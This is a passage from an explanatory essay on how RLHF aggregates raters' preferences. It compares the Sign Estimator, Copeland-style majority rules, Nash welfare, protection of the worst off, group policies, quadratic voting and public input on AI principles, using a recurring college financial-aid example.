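The worst case may be rare, and a rule could do well on ordinary disagreements. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) propose a small change to how developers fit a reward model. The Sign Estimator just counts how many of the raters' choices the scores get wrong, whereas the standard loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily. With enough data, the Sign Estimator puts A above B when most choices between them favour A, provided one set of scores can do this for every pair.

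If raters' preferences are symmetric, most choices go to the output with the higher average utility. Symmetry means that for every rater whose preference is stronger than average by some amount, another rater's is weaker by the same amount. The estimator then recovers the order of average utilities, and their relative sizes if utilities are weighted sums of features. Standard fitting can fail even under symmetry, because it gives less weight to a unit of utility from a rater with strong preferences.

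Aouad and colleagues tested the Sign Estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. A language model estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer to another, in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted utilities to these probabilities and treated the average as the truth. They then simulated individual choices and tried to recover the average from those choices. The Sign Estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true preferences from 63° to 41°, where 0° is a perfect match. It also reduced how often the estimate and the true average disagreed about which answer was better, from 12% or 13% of pairs to about 8%. It did better than a method that sorted raters into two, three or five groups and fitted a reward model to each.

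These preferences weren't exactly symmetric, so the method tolerates some departure from its symmetry assumption. But the simulated people differed only mildly: two people's chances of choosing the same answer differed by ten percentage points on average. The researchers also derived the true utilities from choice probabilities, which can't distinguish people who care more from people who choose more consistently. The test therefore shows that developers can remove a bias in the fitting, not that they can detect unequal stakes. Aouad and colleagues use an example against RLHF in which 70% of people prefer one option by 1 and 30% prefer the other by a large amount. Most choices still favour the majority's option, so the Sign Estimator would get this case wrong as well.

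*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that fitting a reward model to majority choices amounts to the Copeland rule, which scores each output by how many others it beats. An output that beats all the others always gets the highest score, which ordinary pooling doesn't guarantee. In the example with three answers, A would win however often C appeared, so majority labels also reduce the effect of the menu. They do this by discarding the size of each majority, which is weak evidence of how strongly people feel.

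Xiao and colleagues think this helps explain why ordinary RLHF works well in practice, since usually only one rater judges each pair, which has the same effect. But one rater's choice doesn't reliably show what the majority prefers. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, a randomly chosen rater picks B 40% of the time, and most of a randomly chosen panel of five picks B 32% of the time.

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If a third of raters rank three outputs A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The three outputs tie under Copeland. With Nash learning, the model gives each output a third of the time, so people who ask the same question get different answers at random.

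In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved that a reward model with weighted features can rank one option above another that everyone prefers. Such a model can also fail to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, even when it could have done so.

To see how unanimity can fail, suppose answer D has slightly less of one feature than answer C and slightly more of another. Three quarters of raters like both features but care much more about the second. The rest dislike the first feature and are indifferent to the second. Everyone therefore prefers D, for different reasons. But in the paper's example, comparisons among the other answers make the fitted weight positive on the first feature and almost zero on the second, so C gets the higher score.

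Majority labels don't solve this, because in the same setting any rule that uses only majority preferences must sometimes overrule a unanimous one. Ge, Halpern and colleagues design a version of the Copeland voting rule that is constrained to respect unanimous preferences. This constraint is hard to object to, but it doesn't help when preferences conflict, as they do over the grant.

### Protecting the worst off, and Nash welfare

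A developer could maximise the utility of the worst-off group, or Nash welfare (the product of people's utilities), instead of trying to estimate the sum better. The next table compares these aims for two groups of equal size and three possible answers. Each cell gives the first group's utility, then the second's.

| | A | B | C | Largest sum | Largest product | Best for the worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
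| Original numbers | 10, 1 | 7, 3 | 4, 4 | A | B | C |
| Second group's numbers multiplied by 4 | 10, 4 | 7, 12 | 4, 16 | C | B | B |
| 10 added to the second group's numbers | 10, 11 | 7, 13 | 4, 14 | A | A | A |

The last two rows show what each aim requires. Unlike the sum, Nash welfare needs no common unit, but it does need a zero point that corresponds to something real in each person's life. Protecting the worst off requires comparing how well off people are overall.

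Raters' choices don't supply these levels either. In 2024 Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed sorting raters into groups by their choices, fitting a reward model to each group, and training the language model to raise the lowest group's reward. But choices don't reveal the zero point of a group's reward scale, so which group is lowest depends on where the developer sets each zero. The developer needs other evidence, such as income or health, to say who is worst off.

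For Nash welfare, a natural zero is what each person would have without the model. People's valuations then don't need equal units, but differences in their alternatives matter more. A student with a private adviser gains little from any answer, while a student with nobody else to ask gains a lot. Nash welfare multiplies these gains, so it depends on percentage changes, and an extra unit counts for more when it goes to the student with the adviser. A developer that wanted to favour students with poor alternatives would end up favouring those with good ones.

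A single comparison from each person is also not enough for these aims. Halpern and colleagues describe one answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 and another that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, but Nash welfare is higher for the first because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. To apply such a rule, a developer must know how preferences vary across people. A 50–50 split of single choices could come from people who don't care or from two camps that care intensely.

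A second comparison can separate these cases. If indifferent raters judge the same pair twice, half of them give the same answer both times. If the raters belong to two camps with opposing preferences of strength 4, about 96% do. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about the structure of utilities, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole distribution of preferences. A developer could then apply any social welfare function, but would still have to assume that raters who answer consistently care more, when they may only be more careful.

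### Different answers for different users

The conflict over the grant disappears if the chatbot gives answer B to students who need it and answer A to everyone else. Average utility is then 0.425 + 0.6 = 1.025, well above the average from giving everyone the same answer. Each student gets the answer she prefers, so nobody has to compare one student's gain with another's.

Personalised models try to learn each user's preferences from a few choices, and group policies give one pattern of answers to each type of user. Overlapping groups make this harder, because someone in several groups can still get only one answer at a time. Learning separately for every combination would split the data too thinly, since ten groups can overlap in about a thousand ways. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method that learns one policy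 for all the groups together. With enough data, it gives each group the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. The benchmark for each group is the best single mix of answers for its own members. If the members share a favourite answer that the model can give, the guaranteed distortion approaches 1.

The first test of the method used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and expertise. Each person's ratings were turned into one simulated comparison, and other people's ratings were used to measure the results. A second test did the same with answers to "Why is the sky blue?", rated by a language model playing different characters. The table shows the average distortion for whichever group did worst.

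| | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Group policy | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Picking at random, with no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, picking at random protected the worst-off group better than training one policy for everyone, because that training raised the average at some groups' expense. The group policy improved on random picking only slightly. In the second test, random picking did badly partly because two of the six answers were false. Both tests treat equal ratings as equal utilities, and Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgement after seeing part of the data. The results support the idea of group policies, but they don't yet support using them for the advice people ask chatbots for.

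Group policies still require comparing people within each group. If a group consists of everyone aged 18, most members may not need the grant, and they can still outvote those who do, even if their preference for A is mild. Useful groups would have to be based on need, but a chatbot may not know a student's income or have a good reason to ask.

Some decisions affect people other than the user. If a user asks for help writing a fraudulent email, serving the user's preferences would harm the recipient. Halpern and colleagues add that personalised answers can narrow what people read and reinforce views they already hold. So a developer can use separate policies for tone, religious perspective or college advice, but it still needs common rules for what the model will help anyone do.

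### Asking how much people care

A developer could ask raters directly how strongly they feel. This would fill the largest gap in the data if people answered honestly and used the scale in the same way, but it also gives them a reason to exaggerate. Other rules don't remove that reason. People exaggerate their benefits to influence a sum, and their hardship to influence a rule that protects the worst off. In the first row of the table of two groups, the rule that protects the worst off picks C. If the first group claimed that C was worth only 2 to it, the rule would pick B, which gives that group 7 instead of 4.

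How long raters take to choose may also show how strongly they feel, because people tend to decide faster when they see a large difference between the options. Few raters would think to manipulate their response time if they didn't know it was being measured. But response time also depends on reading speed and fluency, so a rater working in her second language could appear to care less than she does.

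Equal credits would at least stop people from exaggerating everything at once. Suppose each student in the college example has 100 quadratic voting credits for ten questions. The 85% who don't need the grant care equally about every question, with a strength of 0.5, so they each cast 3.2 votes on whether to mention it. The other 15% care about that question with a strength of 4 and about the rest with a strength of 0.5, so they each cast 9.4 votes on whether to mention the grant. Among 100 students, A gets about 269 votes and B gets 140, so A still wins.

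Credits fail these students, as they failed Rosa, because the students have more at stake in the whole ballot. If one of the other questions mattered as much to the majority as the grant does to the minority, each member of the majority would cast only 1.2 votes on the grant, and B would win by 140 to about 100.

Credits are also harder for raters to use than for legislators. A legislator can look through a list of bills before spending any credits, while a rater usually sees one pair of outputs at a time and doesn't know whether the next will matter more. A developer could make credits easier to use by first showing raters a short list of policy questions, such as when to mention financial aid. But whoever wrote the list would decide which stakes raters could express.

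### Public input on principles

Developers can also ask the public to help write the principles that a model follows. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. Participants contributed more than 1,100 statements and voted on one another's, casting more than 38,000 votes in total. About half of the ideas in the resulting document overlapped with those in Anthropic's own principles. Anthropic then trained a model on the public's principles. It scored about as well in tests of language and mathematics as a model trained on the company's principles, and showed less social bias.

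Letting people add statements gives them more alternatives than raters have, since a rater who dislikes both outputs in a pair can't write a third. But the votes don't record how strongly people feel, and the researchers still had to remove duplicates and reword statements into instructions. They favoured statements supported by groups with different opinions, using a score that multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. A statement that 65% of each of two groups support gets 0.42, while one that 90% of one group and 40% of the other support gets 0.36, even if the first group is much larger. This protects small groups from being outvoted, provided that each shows up as a distinct group in the votes. Students who need the Pell Grant may not form a distinct group if they agree with other students about most things.

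AI can also help people look for common ground. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, which reads people's opinions on a public question, drafts statements for the group, and revises them after criticism. In trials with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. So software can draft statements people will endorse, but a statement can win wide support by leaving out what matters most to a minority.

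### Keeping the sum or dropping the claim

Aouad and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to defend average utility as the right target. A developer that gives everyone the same answer must trade some people's gains against others', and people with a lot at stake will repeatedly lose out under a rule that doesn't account for the size of those gains. On this view, the problem is the evidence, which needn't come only from raters' choices. Feeding America used the number of people each food bank served as a measure of need. Similarly, a company could find out how many students miss out on grants they could have claimed, and how much money they lose.

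Such evidence needn't be precise. Since 85% of students prefer A and 15% prefer B, B has the higher average utility if the grant matters more than 5.7 times as much to each student who needs it as the extra space for essays does to each of the others. A developer could defend the judgement that it does without knowing whether the true figure is 8 or 40. Such judgements would be harder to defend for thousands of everyday questions whose consequences nobody has studied.

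The data can't support a claim to measure welfare. Every method above either assumes something about how people's scales relate or avoids the comparison. Many raters are also judging what a good answer is, not reporting their own gains. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. For example, an AI college adviser might have to mention financial aid to every student, because people who don't know how much money they will have can see why they might need it. They can accept this rule without putting a number on anyone's well-being.

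However, agreement also depends on people's alternatives, and people without any accept worse terms. A student with no other adviser may agree to use a chatbot that never mentions the grant, because otherwise she would get no advice. If the company treated her agreement as proof that the rule was fair, it would make the same mistake as an analyst who takes a low bid as a sign that the bidder doesn't care.
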